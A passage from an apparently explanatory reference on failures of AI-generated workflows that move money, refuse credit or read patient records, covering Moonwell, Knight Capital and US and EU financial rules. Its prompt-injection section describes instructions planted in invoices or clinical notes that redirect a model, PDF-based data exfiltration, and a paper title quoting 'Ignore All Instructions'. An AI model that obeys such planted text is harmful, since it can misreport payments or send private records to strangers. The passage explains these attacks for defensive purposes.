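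Tang and colleagues point out that these checks look for malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous data but do not fully compare the values with the original invoice. If text recognition reads a new invoice for $1,800 as $1,300, the workflow records $1,300 because the amount is a valid number, the invoice is not a duplicate, and nothing in the database contradicts it.

The duplicate check has a similar weakness because it relies on the same reading. It searches mainly by invoice number, so a second copy may look like a new invoice if the model misreads its number. The workflow can fall back on the total and dates, but those come from the same reading. The approval message, as Han describes it, shows the amount already paid, the amount on the new receipt and the new total. A reviewer who doesn't open the original sees only the model's reading of it. The later section on checks considers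 how often reviewers catch such errors.

### Text that a model takes as an instruction

The errors described so far are accidents, but someone can also cause them on purpose. A model receives its instructions and the document it is processing as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. A sentence in an invoice, email or clinical note can therefore act as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Someone might add a line to an invoice instructing the model to report a different total, or a note to a patient's file instructing it to leave that patient off a list.

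*CrackedPDFs* (2026) separates direct injection, where the user types the instruction, from indirect injection, where it arrives in outside material. Workflows are mostly exposed to the indirect form, because they read what strangers send, often with nobody watching. Converting a file to plain text can also remove layout and font details that would have made an injected instruction look suspicious. The risk is highest when the sender gains from the outcome. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes this point about grant applications, which applicants write themselves, and it applies equally to a supplier's invoice or a benefits claim.

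Shadow Escape, an exploit disclosed on 22 October 2025, used malicious PDFs to extract data through language models without the user clicking on anything, according to Khatchadourian and Franco. They name no victims, so although the case shows that such an attack is possible, it isn't evidence that anyone has lost data to it.

Defences against prompt injection are still weak. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that 65.1% of 3,000 test injections succeeded against models writing industrial documents. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) classified 41 papers on proposed remedies. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven off-the-shelf detectors on legal contracts with planted instructions and judged none fit to deploy. One flagged 60.61% of clean contracts, up from 0.59% for its previous version. A general-purpose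 language model did better as a detector and cost little to run, but the study covered only contracts.

Since no detector catches every planted instruction, the damage depends largely on what the model step can access. If the step can only return an amount to a fixed rule, a planted instruction can at worst produce a wrong amount. If the step also has credentials to search patient records and send email, the same instruction could make it send those records to a stranger.

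## What goes wrong when a generated workflow moves money?

The bookkeeper now types a more specific request: "Pay approved supplier invoices; ask a manager above $10,000." A model could turn this into a workflow that starts when an email arrives. A model step reads the supplier's name, the amount, the currency and the bank details from the attached invoice. The workflow looks the supplier up in a list and compares the amount with 10,000. Larger invoices wait at an approval step. A bank connector then sends the payment, and the last step marks the invoice as paid in the ledger.

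The request leaves a lot undecided, starting with the word "approved". It could mean invoices that someone has already approved, or any invoice from an approved supplier. On the first reading, a person has seen every bill before the workflow pays it. On the second, the workflow pays any bill of $10,000 or less from a listed supplier without anyone seeing it. The model has to pick one, and either choice produces a workflow that imports and runs. The workflow described here uses the second reading. Its failures below are hypothetical, and the amounts are invented.

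### A $48,250 invoice paid twice

A manager approves an invoice for $48,250. The workflow sends a payment request and the bank moves the money, but the bank's reply gets lost, and after 30 seconds the payment step returns a timeout error. The builder has set the step to retry after an error, a common setting in the n8n templates that Tang and colleagues studied. The workflow sends the request again, and the bank treats it as a new instruction and pays another $48,250. This time the reply arrives. The ledger shows one payment and the platform records a successful run, but $96,500 has left the account.

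The manager's approval doesn't prevent the second payment, because the retry comes after it. Somebody may find the duplicate when they compare the ledger with the bank statement, or an honest supplier may point it out.

When a payment request times out, the timeout does not show whether the bank has already paid. Always retrying is unsafe because it could pay the supplier twice. Never retrying is also unsafe because the request may not have reached the bank, which would leave the supplier unpaid.

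An idempotency key solves this problem. It is a unique label that the workflow attaches to the payment request. The bank or payment service stores the label with the outcome of the first request. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored outcome and moves no more money. The workflow can then retry safely after a timeout.

The key has to be the same on every attempt, which generated code can easily get wrong. If the payment step creates a random key each time it runs, the retry carries a new key and the bank pays again. A reviewer who only checks that the workflow uses a key could miss this. Creating the key in an earlier step prevents a second payment when the payment step retries, but not when a person sees the error and reruns the whole workflow. A better key combines details from the invoice, such as the supplier's number and the invoice number, so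 that a rerun or a second copy of the same email produces the same key.

Even a well-built key has limits. Some banks' systems don't accept keys, and some services delete them after a while, so a rerun the following week could still pay twice. A misread invoice number can defeat a duplicate check, and it also gives the second copy of the invoice a different key. An invoice paid in two instalments needs a key for each, or the service will treat the second as a repeat and not pay it.

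An ordinary test run doesn't reveal these problems because the bank's reply arrives on time. To find them, the builder would have to block the reply after the bank accepts the payment and see what the workflow does next.

### Payments that skip the manager

A supplier sends six invoices of $9,800 in one week. Each is under the $10,000 limit, so the workflow pays all six, a total of $58,800, without asking the manager. The supplier may have made six deliveries, or may have guessed the limit and split one large bill. Either way, the workflow does what the bookkeeper asked. To catch a split bill, it would have to add up recent payments to the same supplier, and someone would have to decide whether "recent" means a day or a month. Most people would probably test the limit with one invoice below it and one above, and this workflow would pass that test.

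The limit can also fail because the number 10,000 in the workflow's file has no currency. An invoice for £9,500 counts as under the limit, although at $1.30 to the pound it is worth $12,350. An invoice for ¥1,200,000 goes to the manager, although at 150 yen to the dollar it is worth $8,000. A manager who gets many of these unnecessary requests may start approving them without reading.

The payment step can make a currency error much more expensive. If that step sends only the number and the bank connector assumes dollars, the British supplier receives $9,500, which is $2,850 too little. The Japanese supplier would receive $1.2 million if the account held enough money and the manager, used to seeing large yen amounts, approved the request.

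The approval step can also fail when nobody answers. Suppose an invoice for $30,000 arrives while the manager is on holiday. The step waits 24 hours, then passes on an empty answer. If the next condition is "stop if the answer is 'reject', otherwise pay", the workflow pays. If it is "pay if the answer is 'approve', otherwise stop", the invoice stays unpaid until someone deals with it. Both versions work correctly whenever the manager answers, so a builder who tests only a yes and a no will see no difference. The builder would also have to test what happens when nobody answers, which might mean waiting a day.

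### New bank details and ignored errors

A fraudster poses as a known supplier and emails an invoice for $9,400, with a note saying the company has changed banks. The model reads the new account number correctly, the supplier's name is on the list, and the amount is below the limit, so the workflow pays the fraudster. No step has malfunctioned, and the fraudster didn't need a prompt injection. The bookkeeper never said where the bank details should come from, so the workflow took them from the invoice. People fall for this trick too, but a clerk who has paid the same account for years might notice the change and phone the supplier.

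Other losses come from the setting that lets a workflow carry on after an error. If the supplier lookup fails because the list is briefly unavailable, the workflow may go on to pay an invoice from anyone. If the payment itself fails, the last step still marks the invoice as paid, even though the supplier has received nothing. When the supplier sends the invoice again, a duplicate check finds it in the ledger as paid and rejects it.

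A builder may have chosen this setting for a sensible reason, such as keeping one bad invoice from holding up fifty others. The setting is reasonable for a step that sends a notification but dangerous for one that controls whether a payment goes out.

### The Moonwell price error

In February 2026 a missing currency conversion, much like the one in the £9,500 example, caused losses at Moonwell, a lending service that runs on public blockchains. Users deposit one crypto token as collateral to borrow others. Programs on the blockchain handle the loans automatically and rely on a feed, called an oracle, for each token's price.

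One of the tokens was cbETH, which the crypto exchange Coinbase issues. It represents ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, that owners have locked up to earn rewards. The rewards add up over time, so by February one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To get its price in dollars, a program has to multiply that exchange rate by the dollar price of ether:

1.12 ether × about $1,960 per ether ≈ $2,200

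Moonwell did not multiply the cbETH/ETH exchange rate by the dollar price of ETH. Its post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, says the oracle used "only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". The programs therefore treated that rate as a price in dollars and valued a $2,200 token at $1.12.

Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account on a site that covers crypto losses, gives the most detail. The error went live at 6:01 p.m. UTC on 15 February, when Moonwell made a routine upgrade to its price feeds that its token holders had voted for.

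When a borrower's collateral is no longer worth enough to cover the loan, Moonwell lets anyone repay part of the loan and take collateral of similar value, with a small bonus. This process, called liquidation, normally protects the lenders. Bots watch for such loans and liquidate them within seconds. At $1.12 per cbETH, almost every loan secured by the token appeared to be short of collateral.

A borrower might have deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. The feed now valued that deposit at $11.20. Not counting the bonus, a bot could repay about $11 of the loan and take all 10 tokens. The borrower would lose the collateral and still owe about $9,989. With the collateral gone, the borrower would have little reason to repay. Lenders call an unpaid loan like this bad debt.

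Bots took 1,096 cbETH in total, worth about $1,230 at the wrong price and about $2.4 million on the market.

A smaller group instead used the error to borrow large amounts of cbETH against a little collateral, because the feed priced cbETH at almost nothing. According to Rekt, Moonwell had $1,779,045 of bad debt across eleven tokens, including $1,033,393 in cbETH. Most of the cbETH debt probably came from this group.

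Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the limit on new cbETH borrowing almost to zero. That stopped the second group but not the bots, because existing loans still used the wrong price. Correcting the feed took five days because it required a vote and then a compulsory wait, known as a timelock. Protos reports that Moonwell could not skip either step. A timelock gives users a chance to withdraw their money before a harmful change takes effect, but here it delayed the correction of a known error. The bookkeeper, by contrast, could switch off a faulty invoice workflow immediately.

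### Who lost the money

MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026) reports that a review of the liquidations found about $2.68 million in net losses among roughly 181 borrowers, or almost $15,000 each on average. Moonwell acknowledged that the borrowers had done nothing wrong. Adding these losses to the $1.78 million of bad debt could count some of the loss twice, because a borrower who lost the collateral but never repaid the loan still has the borrowed money.

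Moonwell proposed to pay these borrowers about $310,000 first, roughly 12% of their losses, and the rest over time from future income. The first payment would come from the treasury of a related project that Moonwell was closing, and both projects' token holders had to vote on the plan. After an earlier loss in October 2025, Moonwell had considered a proposal, published on the voting site Goverland, to repay bad debt from its reserves. Token holders voted overwhelmingly to do so, according to Rekt. In February, the borrowers cited that decision when they asked for compensation.

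### Did an AI model write the error?

A regular contributor submitted the faulty change, number 578 in Moonwell's public code, and a note in the code's history credited Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest and strongest model, as co-author. Commentators soon called the code "vibe-coded", a term for software that people build by describing what they want to an AI model, often without reading the result closely. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, says Claude co-authored the faulty code. An AI model wrote that summary, and the OECD says the monitor's entries don't represent its official views.

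The credit shows that Claude worked on the change, but not which lines it wrote. Rekt reports that Claude corrected a check on a number's type, removed an unused line, made the setup skip a repeated step, and added a test that the price was greater than zero. None of these changes determined how cbETH was priced. Rekt still says the AI made the error, without showing that it wrote the faulty setting. The evidence supports only the claim that Claude worked on the change and didn't flag the missing multiplication, so Moonwell is a doubtful example of AI-generated code by this reference's definition.

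People and other software also missed the error. GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, none of them about the price. Human reviewers approved the change, and 99.1% of the votes cast were in favour. Most voters probably relied on the reviewers rather than reading the code.

The security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism. He said even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and he faulted Moonwell for not testing rigorously enough, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

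Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy, quoted by Protos, pointed out that automated tests catch this kind of error whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but that in this case "there was no test case for price sanity". Moonwell did have tests, but the one Claude added checked that the price was above zero, so a price of $1.12 passed. A test that compared the new price with the old one would have failed, because they differed by a factor of almost 2,000.

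Ohtamaa also gave the change to Claude and asked it which price source was wrong and why. Rekt doesn't report Claude's answer. Even a correct answer would prove little, because Ohtamaa had already told Claude that something was wrong with the ether rate, a hint the original reviewers didn't have.

Other commentators pointed to the contributor's GitHub profile, which showed more than 1,000 saved code changes in one week, or over 140 a day. AI tools make that pace possible, but one person could not closely check that many changes. The profile doesn't show how carefully anyone checked this particular change.

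### Moonwell's other losses

Moonwell had lost money to bad prices before, and it did so again six months later. Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, lists the four cases:

| Date | What went wrong | Reported loss | Reported AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | Price feeds and exchanges disagreed during a market crash | $1.7 million of bad debt | None |
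| 4 November 2025 | A feed gave an absurdly high price for a token called wrsETH | $3.7 million of bad debt | None |
| 15 February 2026 | The cbETH price left out the conversion to dollars | $1.78 million of bad debt | Claude was credited as co-author of the change |
| 27 August 2026 | An attacker pushed up the price of a token called MAMO | Almost $9 million taken | None |

In November the feed valued one wrsETH at about 1.65 million ether, or roughly $5.8 billion, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. An attacker began borrowing against the token within 30 seconds. Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, a post for the security firm Halborn, says the attacker also stole about $1 million. The pricing error followed a $129 million hack of another service, Balancer, which had disrupted trading in the token. Protos reports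 that the same attacker apparently exploited both the October and November errors.

In the August case, by contrast, the price feeds were set up correctly. The attacker spent a reported $7 million buying MAMO, a thinly traded token, which raised its market price, and then borrowed other tokens against it. The attacker lost an estimated $3.8 million selling the MAMO afterwards, much less than the borrowed tokens were worth. Comparing the feed with the market price might not have caught this, because the market price itself had moved.

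February's bad debt was only about 11% of the four losses combined. Moonwell clearly had a pricing problem that didn't depend on AI. It had also received two warnings in the previous five months that its system would act on an implausible price, but it still had no test for such prices when it deployed the cbETH change.

### Why few other cases are public

There are few public accounts of other losses from generated code in payments, accounting or trading in 2025 and 2026. The best-known failures of financial software, such as Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012, involve code that people wrote.

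Moonwell was easier to investigate than most companies. Its transactions are on public blockchains, so outsiders could count the tokens the bots had taken and trace them to individual loans. Its code was also public, and the contributor had left the credit to Claude in the code's history. Without that credit, the February loss would probably have looked like another price-feed error.

A company that pays an invoice twice leaves no such public trail. It may get the money back from the supplier within a week and has little reason to announce the mistake. Its staff may not know that an AI model built the workflow, especially if a contractor set it up or a programmer pasted in code from a chat window. An accountant who finds the second payment would probably record it as a duplicate without noting who or what wrote the software.

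Crypto cases are therefore probably overrepresented among public examples, and small losses in ordinary businesses are probably missing. Public examples may also be scarce because few companies yet let generated workflows send money without a person checking each payment. Public reports can't show which explanation matters more. To find out, companies would have to record how each workflow was built and keep that record alongside their payment errors.

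## What do financial rules require of software that moves money or refuses credit?

Which financial rules apply depends mostly on who runs the software and what it does, and very little on who wrote it. A bank that pays the wrong account is responsible for the mistake whether an employee, a contractor or an AI model wrote the code. The same goes for a broker that floods an exchange with orders or a lender that refuses a loan unlawfully. But the rules don't cover all companies equally. The bookkeeper's company isn't a bank, so bank examiners have no authority over its invoice workflow, although they do examine the bank that carries out the payments.

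### Is a generated workflow a "model"?

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). For 15 years, a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was their main guidance on the risks of bank models, such as formulas that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Banks that followed the letter tested each model before use, had independent experts challenge it, and kept monitoring it afterwards.

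On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced that letter with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as fixed, rule-based software unless such theories underpin the software's design or use. The 2011 definition was wider because it lacked the word "complex" and also counted mathematical theories. A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI (which produces text or code) and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly.

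An AI-generated workflow can therefore fall outside the guidance for two separate reasons. The AI model that wrote it is generative, and the finished workflow usually consists of fixed rules. What counts is the kind of calculation the workflow performs when it runs:

| What the workflow does | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compares an invoice with $10,000 and pays it | No | Fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |
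| Asks a language model to read the invoice | No | Generative AI is out of scope |
| Estimates a borrower's chance of default with a statistical formula | Yes | It is a model, even if an AI wrote the code |
| Refuses borrowers below an income limit that the bank set from past default rates | Arguably | The rule is fixed, but statistics underpin it |

The exclusion matters less because the guidance doesn't bind banks. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say examiners won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. The OCC also withdrew several older documents at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models and its appendix on legal compliance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

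Still, the exclusion now lets a bank follow the guidance without independently validating a fixed rule, even though validation could find a missing income limit or a currency error.

### Duties that still apply to banks

The agencies also say in the footnote that excludes generative AI that a bank's own risk management should determine what controls such tools need. They warn in another footnote that examiners can still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

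Banks also have a general duty to maintain internal controls. Standards that the agencies issued under a 1991 law call for controls suited to a bank's size and the risk of its activities, including clear lines of responsibility, procedures to protect assets, and compliance with the law. These standards apply to AI-generated payment workflows just as they do to payments made by employees.

A joint final rule from the OCC and FDIC narrows what the agencies treat as unsafe or unsound, focusing their supervision and enforcement on material financial risks, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026). If a faulty workflow took an extra $30 from each of 3,000 customers, the $90,000 total would hardly threaten a large bank's finances, so the customers would have to rely mainly on consumer law.

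The agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party risk covers contractors and software suppliers. The agencies now want to replace it. They say banks often applied it too broadly and read its examples as requirements, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026). Under the proposal, a bank would match its checks to each supplier's risk and could accept some remaining risk. Comments were due by 16 November, but on 13 November the Federal Reserve announced an extension in *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance therefore remained in place.

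On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap left by SR 26-2 with a framework for examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The framework uses "Super Intelligence" for what the agency used to call artificial intelligence, following an executive order of October 2026. Examiners can classify a system by the consequences of its failure, how much authority it has, and how closely people oversee it. In an example that fits the bookkeeper's workflow well, the OCC (2026) says "a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions" could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. So a fixed workflow that was too simple to count as a model in April could be classified as high risk in November, at least if the examiner regards it as an agent.

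Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes a framework with four illustrative risk tiers, in which real-time credit decisions fall in the highest and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. If a system goes wrong, a bank may need to identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person, and check independently that it has put things right.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the controls the OCC suggests for agents, including least privilege, limits on how fast they can act, and a kill switch. A bank remains accountable for AI inside a supplier's product, even when the AI comes from another company that has no contract with the bank. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) adds that a human reviewer needs the information,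 authority and time to reject an action, so clicking a button is not enough. These are suggestions, and the OCC told examiners that it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

Examiners were asking about AI before the framework appeared. In June, regulators asked banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they wanted to know how banks limit, approve, track and shut down AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

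State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them small, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A small bank not covered by SR 26-2 may therefore still have to explain its workflows to a state examiner.

In April the federal agencies also promised that "in the near future" they would issue a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, but there was no public sign of it by early December. The FDIC has published a separate request of its own, on technology examinations. It mentions agentic AI and asks how examiners can tell controlled experiments from unsafe ones, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

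### Limits on trading software, and the Knight Capital loss

Rules for stockbrokers are much more specific. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). It applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so through them.

The broker must have automatic checks that block certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with a price or size outside set bounds, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep the checks under its direct control and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

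The first case under the rule concerned Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US stocks. People wrote Knight's software years before language models could write code, so the case is a precedent, not an example of harm from generated code. The SEC's 2013 order describes what happened.

Knight used a program called a router to split large orders into small ones and send them to exchanges. In 2012 Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a marker on an order that tells software how to handle it. That flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the router. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once an order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

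In late July a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check. When trading began on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing stopped it once it had bought or sold enough.

Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

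In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stocks it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost.

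The Market Access Rule is useful against errors nobody has thought of. A capital limit that worked would have stopped the orders even if no one at Knight remembered that Power Peg existed. It would do the same for an AI-generated trading workflow with a fault its reviewers had missed.

No such rule covers the bookkeeper's workflow, but the company could copy the idea by capping the workflow's payments at $50,000 a day. With that limit, the workflow would have paid five of the six $9,800 invoices and held the last. The limit would also have blocked the second payment of $48,250 if it counted every request sent to the bank. A limit based on the ledger total would not have blocked the duplicate, because the ledger showed only one payment.

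The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. It suggested that firms consider limiting what agents can do, tracking their actions and deciding when a person must approve them.

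FINRA requires the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to register and pass an exam. An AI model can't register, so this duty would probably fall on the person who directs it.

### Change control and separation of duties

Companies with publicly traded shares have accounting duties whether or not they are in finance. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, managers must assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. The chief executive and chief financial officer sign certifications, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. An older law requires public companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions happen only as management has authorized. The manager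 approved only one payment of $48,250, so the second was not authorized.

The Act doesn't mention workflows or list technical controls. Auditors fill in the detail, and two of the things they look for matter here.

The first is change control. Before a change to software that feeds the accounts goes live, the company should be able to show who requested, tested and approved it. A bookkeeper who types "also handle credit notes" into a chat window has made such a change, perhaps a larger one than intended, because some tools rewrite the whole workflow each time. The chat may be the only record of the request. n8n's optional review before publishing could supply part of the evidence if the company switches it on and keeps the results.

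The second is separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person can both cause and hide an error or theft. One employee might add new suppliers and another release payments. The person who writes a payment program should not be the only person who can put it into production. A generated workflow can accidentally remove this separation. If it runs on one employee's credentials and that employee can also edit it, the employee effectively controls the supplier list, the payment and the ledger entry.

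A company can fail this test without losing money, because auditors judge a weakness by the size of the misstatement it could reasonably allow. A duplicate payment of $48,250 is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but the lack of a control to prevent it may be serious if the same workflow also handles invoices for $20 million.

Smaller private companies generally have no such legal duty. The bookkeeper's employer may have only its own habits and any requirements in its contracts with a bank or lender.

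The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, payment firms, insurers and many other financial companies since January 2025, requires them to record, test, approve and verify changes to their computer systems. All but the smallest must test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year, using independent testers who may be their own staff. The tests can include source code reviews and full runs from start to finish. Firms selected by regulators must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. DORA does not exempt payment workflows written by an AI model.

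### Mistaken transfers from personal accounts

Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, gives consumers the right to have errors in electronic transfers investigated and corrected. If a bank's workflow sends a customer's $1,200 rent payment, gets no reply, and sends it again, the second transfer is an error under the rule.

The customer has to report an error within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or usually up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money in the meantime. Once the bank finds that an error occurred, it must correct it within one business day. New accounts and some kinds of transfer have longer deadlines.

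This procedure requires the bank to investigate, but it mostly relies on the customer to notice the error. A customer who doesn't read statements may miss a small duplicate payment, and a workflow that takes an extra $3 from each of thousands of people could run for months before enough of them complain.

Regulation E also leaves out two cases that matter for generated workflows. It protects only personal accounts, so the bookkeeper's company would have to rely on its contract with the bank, general commercial law and the supplier's honesty. It also gives little help when a workflow the customer built makes a mistake, such as paying the rent twice, because the bank has correctly followed both instructions.

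Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers, but generally not when the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made the transfer. The rule's wording predates AI agents, and it is unclear how it applies when an agent with access to a consumer's bank account exceeds its instructions. Lawmakers have raised concerns about reports of agents taking unauthorized actions in consumers' accounts, according to FedScoop.

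### A refused loan and the reasons for it

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant why. The Act covers business as well as consumer credit, according to NCLC (2026), a consumer-law center. For an ordinary consumer application, the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application and either give the main reasons or explain how to get them. Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low.

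The Act also forbids lenders to discriminate because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Under Regulation B, a lender may consider how much income someone has and how likely it is to continue, but can't discount or exclude income because it comes from a public program. The same protection covers pensions and part-time wages. The official commentary counts Social Security, unemployment benefits and food assistance as public assistance.

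Suppose a loan manager types, "Decline applicants who earn less than $2,500 a month." The AI model interprets "earn" as wages and compares the wages field on the application form with 2,500. An applicant receives $1,450 a month from a part-time job and $1,200 in Social Security disability benefits, for a total of $2,650. The workflow counts only the $1,450 and refuses the loan. Another step then sends a letter that gives the reason as "insufficient income".

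The workflow has caused two legal violations. It excluded income that the lender had to consider, and the letter is misleading because the applicant's income was above the limit. An accurate letter would have revealed the first violation by stating that the lender did not count the applicant's Social Security. The applicant knows what income they reported and might guess that something is wrong, but they don't know the limit.

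Regulation B excuses some inadvertent electronic errors, including errors in notices, if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. That excuse doesn't cover the rule on excluding income, so even a lender with good procedures could be liable for the refusal. An applicant can sue without waiting for a regulator.

As with the benefits office's missing income limit, a test would expose this fault only if it included the right case, which here is an applicant with benefit income and wages below the limit. Once somebody finds the fault, the lender can look for other applicants it wrongly refused, because Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months.

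When a model step makes the decision, there may be no rule that explains it. If the lender asks the model for a reason, the model may produce a plausible one that had little to do with the result. In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB said that lenders must give accurate reasons however complex the algorithm is, and that they can't pick the closest reason from the bureau's sample form if it isn't the real one. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its older guidance, but the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, and both still require specific reasons.

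### How the credit rules stand in late 2026

A CFPB final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 made three main changes to other parts of Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). It removed liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking rule disproportionately excludes a protected group even though the lender didn't intend it. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's abstract, in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists the same three subjects. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons or the rule on public-assistance income.

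The wages-only filter is still unlawful because it excludes a kind of income that Regulation B protects by name. A filter that requires two years in the same job doesn't mention any protected characteristic, but it might refuse many more people with disabilities or recent immigrants. Before July, an applicant could have challenged that filter under Regulation B by showing this effect. The amended rule no longer allows that challenge, unless a court overturns the rule.

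Enforcement has weakened too. The CFPB closed all open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). It now concentrates on intentional discrimination with identifiable victims, so a lender that generated an unlawful filter by accident may be a low priority. CFPB examiners still review the risks of lending models, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures* (2026), but the bureau removed references to disparate impact from their instructions in July.

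Courts may still reverse the change, but the amended rule applies in the meantime. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue it (Legal 500, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments*, 2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) describes the case on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. An earlier lawsuit was already moving ahead in August (Ballard Spahr, *Mortgage Banking Update*, 2026).

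Some states are moving the other way. Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions, and 14 state attorneys general have reaffirmed their support for such protections. A national lender that uses the two-year job filter might therefore satisfy the CFPB but break Illinois law.

In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). PYMNTS adds that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the rental history. If it came from a credit bureau or a similar agency, the lender must name the agency, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If it came directly from a landlord, the applicant can ask what kind of information the lender used, but gets less help in correcting it.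 A workflow that switches between these sources may therefore need a different refusal letter, even if the lending rule stays the same.

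## What goes wrong when a generated workflow opens patient records?

A workflow that only reads data can still do harm by passing on what it reads. Suppose a clinic has 12,000 patients and eight clinicians, and on a typical morning 40 patients are overdue for a test. The clinic manager types, "Every weekday at 7 a.m., email each clinician a list of patients who are overdue for a test."

The generated workflow starts on a schedule. One connector signs in to the records database and fetches the patients, and another fetches recent results from the laboratory's system. A code step matches patients to results and works out who is overdue. A model step turns the names into a short message, and an email step sends it. The emails arrive on time and nearly everyone listed is overdue, so the manager has no reason to look further.

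### Reading 12,000 records to list 40

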